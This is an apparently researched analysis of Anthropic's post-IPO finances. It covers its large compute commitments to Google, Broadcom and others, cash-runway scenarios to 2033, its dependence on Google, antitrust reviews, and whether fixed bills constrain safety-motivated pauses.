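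Anthropic presents its ties with the big technology companies as an advantage because they bring it customers as well as computing. It also acknowledges in the prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and source of finance creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Anthropic says money from the public offering could give it more freedom to choose equipment and lenders.

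The most persuasive critics worry mainly that so much depends on a few companies, which is a risk even if every sale is genuine. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. Anthropic has real customers, but lenders and suppliers are counting on far more revenue than those customers now provide.

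Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argues that guarantees may make each loan safer for the lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A bank might limit what it lends to Anthropic but treat a loan guaranteed by Broadcom as a separate, safer investment. If many lenders did this, a failure at Anthropic would leave them all making claims on Broadcom at once.

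Semafor compares the guarantees with those of Ambac and MBIA, insurers that lent their top credit ratings to more than $1 trillion of debt before 2008. When losses mounted, the insurers lost those ratings, and the bonds they had insured lost them too. Broadcom is in a much better position because it has a large business besides guarantees, and its two known guarantees for Anthropic's chips total at most about $72 billion.

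Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time. S&P downgraded it over the earlier guarantee, according to Capacity's *How Google's $150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance*.

Broadcom's guarantee is most likely to be expensive when Broadcom's business is weak. Reuters reports that Anthropic is expected to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose those orders and have to help repay the lenders. It would also be trying to sell used TPUs to a small group of buyers that no longer included Anthropic, which had needed the most.

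## Whether Anthropic can pay

Google, Broadcom and the lenders behind the leased chips are counting on Anthropic to pay its bills for years. Anthropic could easily meet the Google minimum if it had no other bills, since one quarter's revenue now covers the average annual payment. But it has promised its suppliers $895.4 billion in total, so its ability to pay Google depends on how much money it has left after paying the others.

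### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A company has high operating leverage when most of its costs stay the same however much it sells. Suppose a company rents computers for $70 million a year and spends another 20 cents on each dollar of sales. If it sells $100 million of services, its profit is $10 million. If sales rise by 20%, the rent doesn't change and profit rises to $26 million. If sales instead fall by 20%, the company loses $6 million.

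Anthropic is in this position on a much larger scale. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own contracts require it to pay more than six times that amount in the year from October 2026.

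Anthropic has been trying to narrow this gap by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. These contracts make its revenue safer, but Anthropic earns less for the same work.

Few customers seem to be leaving so far. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But they move to new models quickly. Grandhi (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could save money in a bad year by training fewer new models, but its customers might then move to a rival's newer ones.

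### Revenue and operating profit

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and more than twice that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The company made its first operating profit in that quarter and had an operating loss in the next.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.83 |
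| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.70 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.39 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The compute costs in the table are calculated from Anthropic's half-year and nine-month totals and its published second-quarter ratio, so they may be slightly off.

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its costs by $4.2 billion, so it kept about 39 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. In early 2025, it had earned $0.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

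The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times. Without it, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8.4% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

Still, the margin had not improved even though revenue had grown by 47%. Compute costs had grown by 77%, partly because Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected the company to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

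### Why the net losses are so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. Most of the loss came from how accountants treat convertible notes.

If an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the note is worth about $3 billion. The company records the $2 billion increase as a loss because it now owes the investor something more valuable, but no cash leaves the company. When the investor converts the note, the company issues new shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the business.

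According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. Grandhi puts the value of Amazon's notes at $108.6 billion at the end of June. *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, in The Business Times, reports $6.2 billion of debt in notes to Amazon, which is probably the amount Anthropic would still owe in cash if Amazon never converted them.

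Anthropic's reserves confirm that the losses were mostly non-cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers this the most striking point in the prospectus. Since its founding, the company had spent less than $10 billion more than it received from customers.

### What is due, and what Anthropic has in the bank

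Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic estimates it will incur $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). The 10 November amendment raised the amount due by the end of 2030 to about $452 billion.

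Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal. It expected to receive $104.8 billion after fees from that sale and the suppliers' private purchase, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (2026). Added to the September balance, that makes about $236.6 billion, enough to cover the next year's committed payments more than three times over without any revenue.

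Anthropic can also borrow up to $15 billion from banks through a credit line. Before the listing, it could raise up to $77 billion more by selling convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, though Google's November purchase has probably reduced that to $67 billion. Some of this money depends on meeting revenue targets, so it may be hardest to get if revenue falls short, which is when Anthropic would most need it.

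### Three scenarios to July 2033

The Google contract ends in July 2033. Whether Anthropic can pay until then depends mostly on how fast revenue grows, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much growth it needs. The assumptions are:

- Anthropic starts in October 2026 with $236.6 billion. It earns no interest, pays no tax and draws no loans.
- Costs other than compute take a third of revenue, as they did in the third quarter without the donation charge. This is probably a little cautious, because some of these costs don't use cash.
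- Committed payments are $69.8 billion in the first year. The rest of the $447.5 billion is spread evenly to the end of 2030, which comes to about $116 billion a year.
- From 2031, committed payments are $80 billion a year, so that slightly less than half of the remaining total falls due by July 2033. This is a guess.
- If Anthropic's revenue outgrows its committed capacity, it buys more, so that compute costs at least 62% of revenue.

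The 62% comes from the brokerage New Street Research, which forecasts that Anthropic will have $505 billion of revenue and nearly $314 billion of compute costs in 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* (2026).

In the first scenario, revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. In the second, it grows by 25% a year from that rate, reaching about $207 billion in the year to September 2031. In the third, it grows by 60% a year until 2030, reaching about $200 billion in 2028 and $510 billion in 2030. The third scenario is close to New Street's forecast and to Anthropic's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which two unnamed people described in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026).

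| Cash left, in billions of dollars | Flat revenue | 25% growth | 60% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 237 | 237 | 237 |
| September 2027 | 212 | 223 | 239 |
| September 2028 | 141 | 178 | 239 |
| September 2029 | 70 | 150 | 252 |
| September 2030 | −1 | 144 | 272 |
| July 2033 | −109 | 178 | Above 272 |

If revenue stays flat, Anthropic would run out of cash in about September 2030. The date doesn't depend much on how the payments are spread. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have its $237 billion plus about $192 billion from customers after other costs. It would owe $447.5 billion, leaving it about $19 billion short.

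Anthropic could postpone this shortage by ending its agreement with SpaceX. If the timetable includes SpaceX's full fees, giving notice in April 2027 would save roughly $70 billion, and the cash would last until about the middle of 2032. Anthropic could also pay some of Broadcom's rent with notes, at up to 13% interest. Selling new shares would be difficult, because investors who had paid for rapid growth would have seen no growth for four years.

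If revenue dropped by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out in the spring of 2030, only about half a year earlier than with flat revenue. The money from the share offering gives Anthropic several years to notice a problem, though the company can't do much about contracts it has already signed.

With growth of 25% a year, Anthropic would still spend more than it earned until 2030, but its cash would never fall below $144 billion. Even growth of 10% a year would be just enough on these assumptions, leaving about $33 billion at the lowest point.

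The calculation is optimistic in some ways, however. It leaves out the later TPU purchases, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, and more than $20 billion of AMD equipment, because neither has a fixed price. If all of that came due by 2030, it would use up the cushion in the 25% scenario. The calculation also assumes Anthropic's prices stay high enough to keep other costs at a third of revenue.

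Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, is more pessimistic about slow growth. In the worst of his three scenarios, revenue reaches only $200 billion by 2036, about 11% growth a year from the present rate, and Anthropic does not survive, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. He reaches this result because he also assumes that margins fall towards those of cheap, mass-market AI and that computing stays scarce and expensive. The combination is realistic, since slow growth and low prices would probably arrive together.

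In the 60% scenario, revenue covers almost every bill as it arrives, and Anthropic spends little of its savings. But Anthropic would need far more computing than it has ordered. New Street expects it to use 30 gigawatts in 2030 and counts 17 of those as under contract. New Street doesn't expect the company to have major financing needs, because suppliers would pay for most of the equipment.

Anthropic could pay Google the minimum for several years in every scenario. Even with flat revenue, it would have about $45 billion a year left for compute after its other costs, and the minimum would take little more than a third of that. But a firm commitment of $200 billion over five years would take $40 billion of that each year, leaving about $5 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and everyone else.

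### The revenue needed to break even

If other costs take a third of revenue, Anthropic breaks even when it earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends on compute, with the extra 50 cents covering the other costs. Ashika Institutional Equities, an Indian brokerage, puts break-even at $1.20 to $1.25, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). That would require other costs to fall to 17–20% of revenue. They fell from about 44% in the second quarter to 34% in the third, excluding the donation charge, so a further drop is plausible.

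At $116 billion of committed payments a year, Anthropic would therefore need about $174 billion of annual revenue to break even with its present costs, or $139 billion to $145 billion on Ashika's figures. Anthropic's own revenue projection for 2028 is higher than both estimates, but it dates from August or earlier, before the company reported its slower third quarter.

Anthropic needs much less revenue to pay its bills than to justify the share price investors once hoped for. econjared (2026) calculates in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that a $2 trillion valuation would require $519 billion of annual revenue within five years. With half that revenue, shareholders would lose about $1 trillion by this estimate, but Anthropic could probably still pay Google.

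### The case for buying early

Anthropic has to order computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. If it waited until customers had signed up, it would have nothing to sell them for a year or more, or would have to pay high short-term prices, as it did in the third quarter. The company told investors that computing supply would limit AI's growth more than demand would, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

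Running out of capacity can also cost more than having too much. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on compute for serving customers. Being a dollar short of capacity could therefore lose it up to $7 of sales, compared with the one dollar wasted if that capacity went unused. The actual loss would be smaller because Anthropic could temporarily move chips from research to serving customers, though slowing its research might reduce later sales.

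This argument holds only while mistakes are small compared with the company's cash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it expected revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grew only fivefold. It would then have bought twice the computing it could use. Anthropic now has much more cash than it did then, but it has also signed much larger contracts.

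### The case against

Growth may slow faster than Anthropic expects. Meta and Microsoft had been spending billions of dollars on Claude but have begun pushing their staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude's programming tool, rose tenfold in less than three months from early August. Many companies have also started limiting how much their engineers spend on AI.

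It is hard to tell how much of the third-quarter slowdown came from such losses. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and in August it cut off customers who had broken its usage policies. Those customers had brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic was right to order more chips if a shortage held sales back, but more chips won't bring back customers who were moving to OpenAI or to cheaper models. Fourth-quarter sales should help show how much the shortage mattered, because more capacity was arriving. thezvi expected growth to pick up after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, a stronger model.

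Falling prices are probably a greater danger than losing customers. Businesses can download open-weight models and run them without paying the developer for each use, and these models are getting closer to the best closed ones. If Anthropic cut its prices by 30% and use of Claude didn't rise, its revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to $1.20, the bottom of Ashika's break-even range. Lower prices usually increase use, but serving that extra use requires more computing.

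The hardware also goes out of date, and Anthropic's leases on Broadcom's TPUs run for five years. A competitor that waited until 2029 could buy better chips and undercut Anthropic, which would still be paying rent on the old ones. This would matter most in a glut of chips, and it matters less while every available chip has a user.

Ashika expects revenue per dollar of compute to fall again in early 2027, as new data centres open before there is enough demand to fill them. A temporary fall would be normal for a company that buys capacity ahead of demand. A ratio still falling a year later would suggest Anthropic had ordered too much.

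### How investors have judged it since the listing

Anthropic has not reported any results since its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares closed at $97.17 that day, fell below the offer price to $81.90 on 24 November and had risen to about $121 by early December. MarketBeat's *Yorkville Ives Initiates Coverage on Anthropic PBC* lists 14 analysts who recommend buying the shares and three who recommend holding them. The brokerage Needham expects revenue to grow by more than 150% in 2027. Applied to New Street's 2026 forecast of $53 billion, that growth would bring 2027 revenue to more than $133 billion, slightly above the roughly $125 billion in the 60% scenario.

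Bond investors are less confident. Several fund managers expect the main rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt one or two notches below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. KBRA, a smaller agency, rated the debt one notch below investment grade in June. Junior debt from Anthropic's chip financing has traded at yields above 10%.

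Both groups could be right. A shareholder can make many times their money if Anthropic grows as fast as Needham expects, so a moderate chance of failure may be worth accepting. A lender gets back only the loan and interest, so they care mainly about how likely the company is to run out of cash. Tony Trzcinka, who manages bond investments at Impax Asset Management, said Anthropic had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

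Aswath Damodaran counts Anthropic's compute leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. He thinks the company's cash gives it several years of leeway if revenue grows quickly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

A rating below investment grade would make it harder to borrow on the scale Anthropic may need. The market for investment-grade American corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion for riskier ones, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Many pension funds and insurers can't buy the riskier bonds. Anthropic has time to earn a better rating because about half of the committed spending falls after 2030. But if its revenue stalled, it would have to borrow in the smaller market as its cash was running out.

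## Anthropic's dependence on Google, and Google's on Anthropic

Anthropic may not be able to do without Google, even if it has the money to pay Google. One company depends on another to the extent that replacing it would be expensive or slow. Dependence differs from ownership, which is a claim on a company's profits and value, and from control, which is the power to make its decisions. A restaurant may depend heavily on its landlord because moving would close it for months, even though the landlord owns none of the business and has no say over the menu.

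Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns shares in it, resells Claude, buys Claude for itself and makes the rival Gemini models. Each role gives Google a different kind of influence.

### Shares without votes

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Google's stake after the listing at 13.4%, or slightly less once the banks' extra shares are counted. Court papers put it at 14% in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google has probably invested about $30 billion since then, but its percentage has slipped because Anthropic also issued shares to others.

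Google's shares in Anthropic carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so Google can't choose any of the directors. The court papers showed that in 2025 it also had no board seat and no right to send an observer.

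If Google sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even someone who bought the whole stake couldn't outvote the founders. But Google has about 1.79 billion shares, nearly twice the number sold in the public offering, so selling them quickly would push the price down. That would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reduce what Google received for its shares.

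The 14.99% cap on Google's stake offers Anthropic little protection because Google can waive it. Doing so would give Google a larger share of Anthropic's profits, but Google would still have no ordinary votes.

It is also unclear how close Google is to the cap. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon has a similar cap of 12% and chose not to waive it, yet the November filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing. Shares probably count differently toward the caps than toward the published percentages.

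### What Google could do as a supplier

Google has more power over Anthropic as a supplier. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that its business could suffer if its computing was "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA.

Google has little reason to cut Anthropic off completely, because a serious breach would let Anthropic out of the contract and its $121.3 billion minimum. The risk of a price increase is harder to judge, because the published terms don't show whether Google can change its prices, and Anthropic blacked out the price of each pod of chips in the contracts it filed, according to Rijo.

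Delay is probably a more realistic danger. Google has been short of capacity and has to divide new TPUs among Anthropic, its other cloud customers and its own Gemini models. If it put Gemini first, Anthropic might get its chips months late. Google would earn less from the contract in the meantime, but Anthropic could lose far more, because it has been making several dollars in sales for each dollar it spends on computing to serve customers. Anthropic's protection depends on the contract's terms for late delivery, which are not public.

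There is no public evidence that Google has used its contract rights to pressure Anthropic. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares don't, but that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way.

Leasing TPUs through Broadcom makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud. Anthropic has those chips for five years, in buildings that Google doesn't run, so Google can't reassign them to another customer. But Anthropic would probably still need Google's software to use the chips well, and would probably need Google's next chip designs when the leases end.

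Replacing TPUs would take a long time, since Anthropic normally orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. At the price Nscale charges for Nvidia chips, Anthropic would also pay roughly $6.6 billion more a year for each gigawatt of leased TPUs it replaced.

### Selling Claude through Google's cloud

Many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts these marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue at 44% for the first nine months of 2026, and also gives their share for each year from 2023. Hindustan Times reports 48% for the first half of 2026, which implies about 40% in the third quarter.

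| Period | Share of revenue through cloud marketplaces | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | |
| 2024 | 32% | |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% | About $6.8 billion |

Anthropic's reliance on the marketplaces may therefore have peaked, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend. The figures also combine all the cloud companies, so they don't show how much of this revenue comes through Google.

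The fees are large and appear to have risen. In 2025 the marketplaces kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million, according to a Reuters analysis. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, but the true figure may be lower because the fees also include payments to other partners. The increase alone was more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on computing to serve all its customers in the same period.

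Google could ask for a higher fee or stop selling Claude. Anthropic wouldn't lose all the sales, because customers could buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Microsoft. But some would have to get a new supplier approved, and a company that already pays Google for everything else might find it easier to switch to Gemini. Anthropic says the cloud companies' sales networks let it reach customers at a scale that would be hard for any one company to match.

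Google also buys Claude for its own use or products, according to Zinner, but the amount it spends does not appear to be public. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so losing one very large buyer would hurt. Google could replace Claude more easily than most customers because it has its own models.

### Google as a competitor

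Google learns a lot about Anthropic, a rival, by supplying it and selling its products. The prospectus warns that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Google knows how much computing Anthropic has ordered from it and when it will arrive, which might help it guess when Anthropic plans to train a large model. Google could also offer customers in its marketplace a discount on Gemini that Anthropic couldn't match without losing money.

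However, Google also makes money when Claude sells. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google's marketplace, Google keeps a fee of perhaps $16 to $35. It may earn more from Anthropic's computing bill, and its stake in Anthropic entitles it to about an eighth of any profit left. A $100 sale of Gemini brings in more revenue, but Google has to pay for the computing and research itself.

This gives Google less reason to harm Anthropic than an ordinary competitor would have. But Google might accept a loss on its Anthropic shares if it thought Gemini was falling too far behind, particularly if Claude threatened its search business. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

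Because Google has several roles, one decision by Google could hurt Anthropic in more than one way. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that if Google or Amazon reduced its commitment after the listing, this would hurt both Anthropic's revenue and its shareholder base. Anthropic would then need new money just when other investors had the most reason to worry.

### Whether using several chips makes Anthropic independent

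The main reply to these concerns is that Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. It runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to EconoTimes. If Google raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic could shift some work elsewhere.

How easily Anthropic could move work to other chips depends on the work. Each kind of chip has its own memory, connections and ways of arranging calculations, so engineers have to adapt a model's most heavily used code to each one. After that, the work of serving customers is fairly easy to move, because each request is a separate job that Anthropic can send to any suitable chip that is free.

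Training a large model is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work together on one job for weeks or months. To switch chips halfway, Anthropic would need another cluster of similar size, and engineers would have to load a saved copy of the model onto it and check that training continued normally. Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research, which includes these training runs but also many small experiments that would be easier to move.

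Supporting several chips also creates more opportunities for mistakes. In September 2025, Anthropic published an engineering report on three faults that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. Two affected TPUs. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for TPUs sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words. Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip at the time, and even a company with years of practice can find it difficult to get the same results from all of them.

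Anthropic told investors that shifting its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

The minimum commitment limits this freedom further. If Anthropic expected to spend only the $121.3 billion minimum at Google and moved $10 billion of that work to Amazon, it would pay Amazon for the work and still owe Google the full minimum. If it expected to spend $200 billion at Google, it could move about $79 billion of work before it had to pay twice. Anthropic's freedom to move work therefore depends on how far its planned spending at Google exceeds the minimum, and that gap is not public.

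Another supplier would also need spare capacity to take on the work. Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter, so it had few idle chips of any kind. TSMC of Taiwan makes all four kinds of chip, and Anthropic says it has at times been unable to meet demand. Buying from four designers does little to protect Anthropic if TSMC falls behind.

Google's minimum makes up about 14% of Anthropic's total commitments to suppliers. Adding the Broadcom leases brings the share tied to TPUs to about 32%, excluding the TPU capacity due from 2028. Anthropic may also become less diversified. If 22V Research is right that chips from Broadcom will provide more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, its other chips will be able to replace only a small part of the TPU supply.

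Using several types of chip still lets Anthropic keep part of its service running if one supplier fails, and choose the cheapest suitable chip for new work. It also helps in negotiations, because Google knows that Anthropic can give its next large order to Amazon or Nvidia. But this bargaining power applies mainly to future contracts, and Anthropic has already committed to Google until 2033.

### What Google would lose if Anthropic faltered

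Google would lose a large customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $16.5 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The commitment also makes up about a fifth of the division's backlog.

Google could lose even more as a shareholder. At the early December price of about $121, its shares in Anthropic were worth roughly $217 billion. A fall to the offer price of $83 would cost Google $68 billion on paper. By comparison, Anthropic's whole minimum commitment would yield about $44 billion of operating profit over more than seven years at Google Cloud's third-quarter margin.

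A paper loss wouldn't stop Google from paying its bills, though. Asianet Newsable calculated that the stake was worth 3.6% to 4% of Alphabet's market value in mid-November, based on the price range before the listing. Even at $121 a share, the stake would be worth only about 6% of Alphabet's value at that time.

Google could find other uses for the TPUs while computing is scarce, but it would struggle to find another buyer of Anthropic's size. Few of its nearly 100 TPU customers are likely to need gigawatts of capacity.

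Anthropic also helps Google compete with Nvidia. Its orders help spread the cost of designing each new chip, and they show other buyers that a leading AI company can train and run its models on TPUs. If Anthropic moved most of its work to Nvidia, some of those buyers might wonder whether TPUs were worth the effort. The potential loss is hard to quantify, but it gives Google a reason beyond any contract to treat Anthropic well.

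Anthropic is probably more dependent on Google than Google is on Anthropic. If the relationship ended suddenly, Google would lose an important but limited part of its business, while Anthropic might spend a year or more without enough computing capacity to serve its customers and train new models. Google's dependence gives Anthropic some protection, because Google can't easily hurt Anthropic without losing money on the contract and on its shares in Anthropic.

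### What competition authorities have decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the partnership in 2024. To investigate it as a merger, the authority had to find that Google had gained at least "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control under British merger law. The authority can consider commercial ties as well as votes when judging influence. That November, it decided that Google had not gained material influence, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

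That decision covered the partnership as it stood in 2024. Google still has no ordinary voting rights, but it has since invested far more money and signed a much larger computing contract. A new review might reach the same conclusion, though it would have to give more weight to commercial dependence.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers, and affect other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers. They also noted that the developers had to spend much of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services. The study did not accuse any of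 the companies of breaking the law.

After a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt it. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

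No competition authority appears to have taken action against the partnership in 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could draw more. If a regulator forced Google to sell its shares in Anthropic, the computing contract could stay in place, and Anthropic would still need Google's chips.

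## Whether fixed compute bills limit Anthropic's freedom to slow down

Google has no say in when Anthropic trains or releases a model, but Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment even if it slows down. Anthropic has told investors that safety checks may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Critics doubt that a company with such large bills would do so when it mattered.

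### How the argument runs

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to making this case. Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, imagines a chief executive facing a delay after the company has promised customers a product and reserved the computing for it. Sharma advises boards to "fund the pause". Before approving a launch, they should have the finance chief model a 90-day delay and work out which computing bills would continue.

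Applied to Anthropic's contracts, the worry becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Anthropic owes most of its compute bills whether or not it uses the computers.
2. To pay them for years, it needs growing revenue or new money from investors.
3. Both depend on having models at the frontier, meaning about as capable as any rival's.
4. A long pause would let rivals pull ahead, so Anthropic could hardly afford one.

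This chain is an inference from the contracts. Sharma asks whether a delay would cause a financial crisis but doesn't claim that it would at Anthropic.

Anthropic would owe most of its compute bills even if it slowed down, because SpaceX is the only one of its largest suppliers that it can leave at short notice.

Fixed bills also remove a saving that would normally make a pause easier. Canceling a $1 billion training run saves a company $1 billion if it pays for computing by use, but almost nothing if it has already promised to pay for the computers. Anthropic spent $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If research took more than half of that, as it did earlier in the year, halting it would have saved about $5 billion on pay-by-use terms. Under its actual contracts, Anthropic would save only what it spends above its minimums and on short-term capacity.

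### What each kind of pause would cost

Anthropic could stop training new models, hold back a finished model, or stop serving models that customers already use.

If Anthropic stopped training models, customers would notice nothing at first, but revenue would fall later as rivals released better ones. If it held back a finished model, it would lose the sales that model would have made but keep selling the older ones. It could still use the new model for its own research, which would protect its technical lead but leave some of the danger. If it stopped serving its existing models, it would immediately lose about $17 billion of revenue a quarter.

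The table shows estimates of how long Anthropic's money would last in each case. The estimates use the same starting cash and committed payments as the three revenue scenarios to July 2033, and hold other costs at $5.7 billion a quarter.

| What happens | Cash used in the first three months | When the cash would run out |
|---|---|---|
| Training or releases stop, and sales stay at the third-quarter level | $6 billion | About September 2030 |
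| Training or releases stop, and half of sales disappear at once | $15 billion | Mid-2029 |
| Anthropic withdraws all its products | $23 billion | About October 2028 |

Even if Anthropic had no products for three months, it would use only about a tenth of the cash, so it could pass Sharma's 90-day test. The claim that it needs growing revenue or new money to pay its bills is therefore true over four years but not over one year.

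The last row is too optimistic, because a company that withdrew its only products for a year would lose many of its customers and staff, and so be in serious trouble long before the cash ran out. A partial withdrawal is more likely. If one model turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could move customers back to an older one and keep some of the revenue.

### What the computers could do during a pause

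If Anthropic stopped training, it could use some of the freed chips to serve customers rather than leave them idle. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic says computing capacity, not demand, limits its business. A short training pause might therefore even raise revenue for a while, but the benefit would shrink as the models aged and fewer people wanted the extra capacity.

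Some of the chips could also be used for safety research. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

It is unclear how many chips safety research could use, or how strictly Anthropic would separate it from other work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

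No published account of the contracts mentions a rule about what Anthropic must use the computers for. This is only moderate evidence that no such rule exists, because Rijo lists a chip lease and several financing agreements among the prospectus's exhibits, but not the cloud contract with Google. It would be odd, though, for Google to require Anthropic to train new models, since Google receives the minimum payment either way.

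### Whether customers would leave

Whether Anthropic needs new frontier models to sustain its revenue is harder to judge. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, but this figure mostly measures how quickly customers move from one version of Claude to the next. It is weak evidence that sales would collapse without new models, because many customers would keep using the current version until a rival offered something better.

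Freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the Chinese company Moonshot sold access to one for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that stopped improving its models for four months could lose its lead over models that anyone can run.

Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. The company was ahead at the time, so its older models could still compete.

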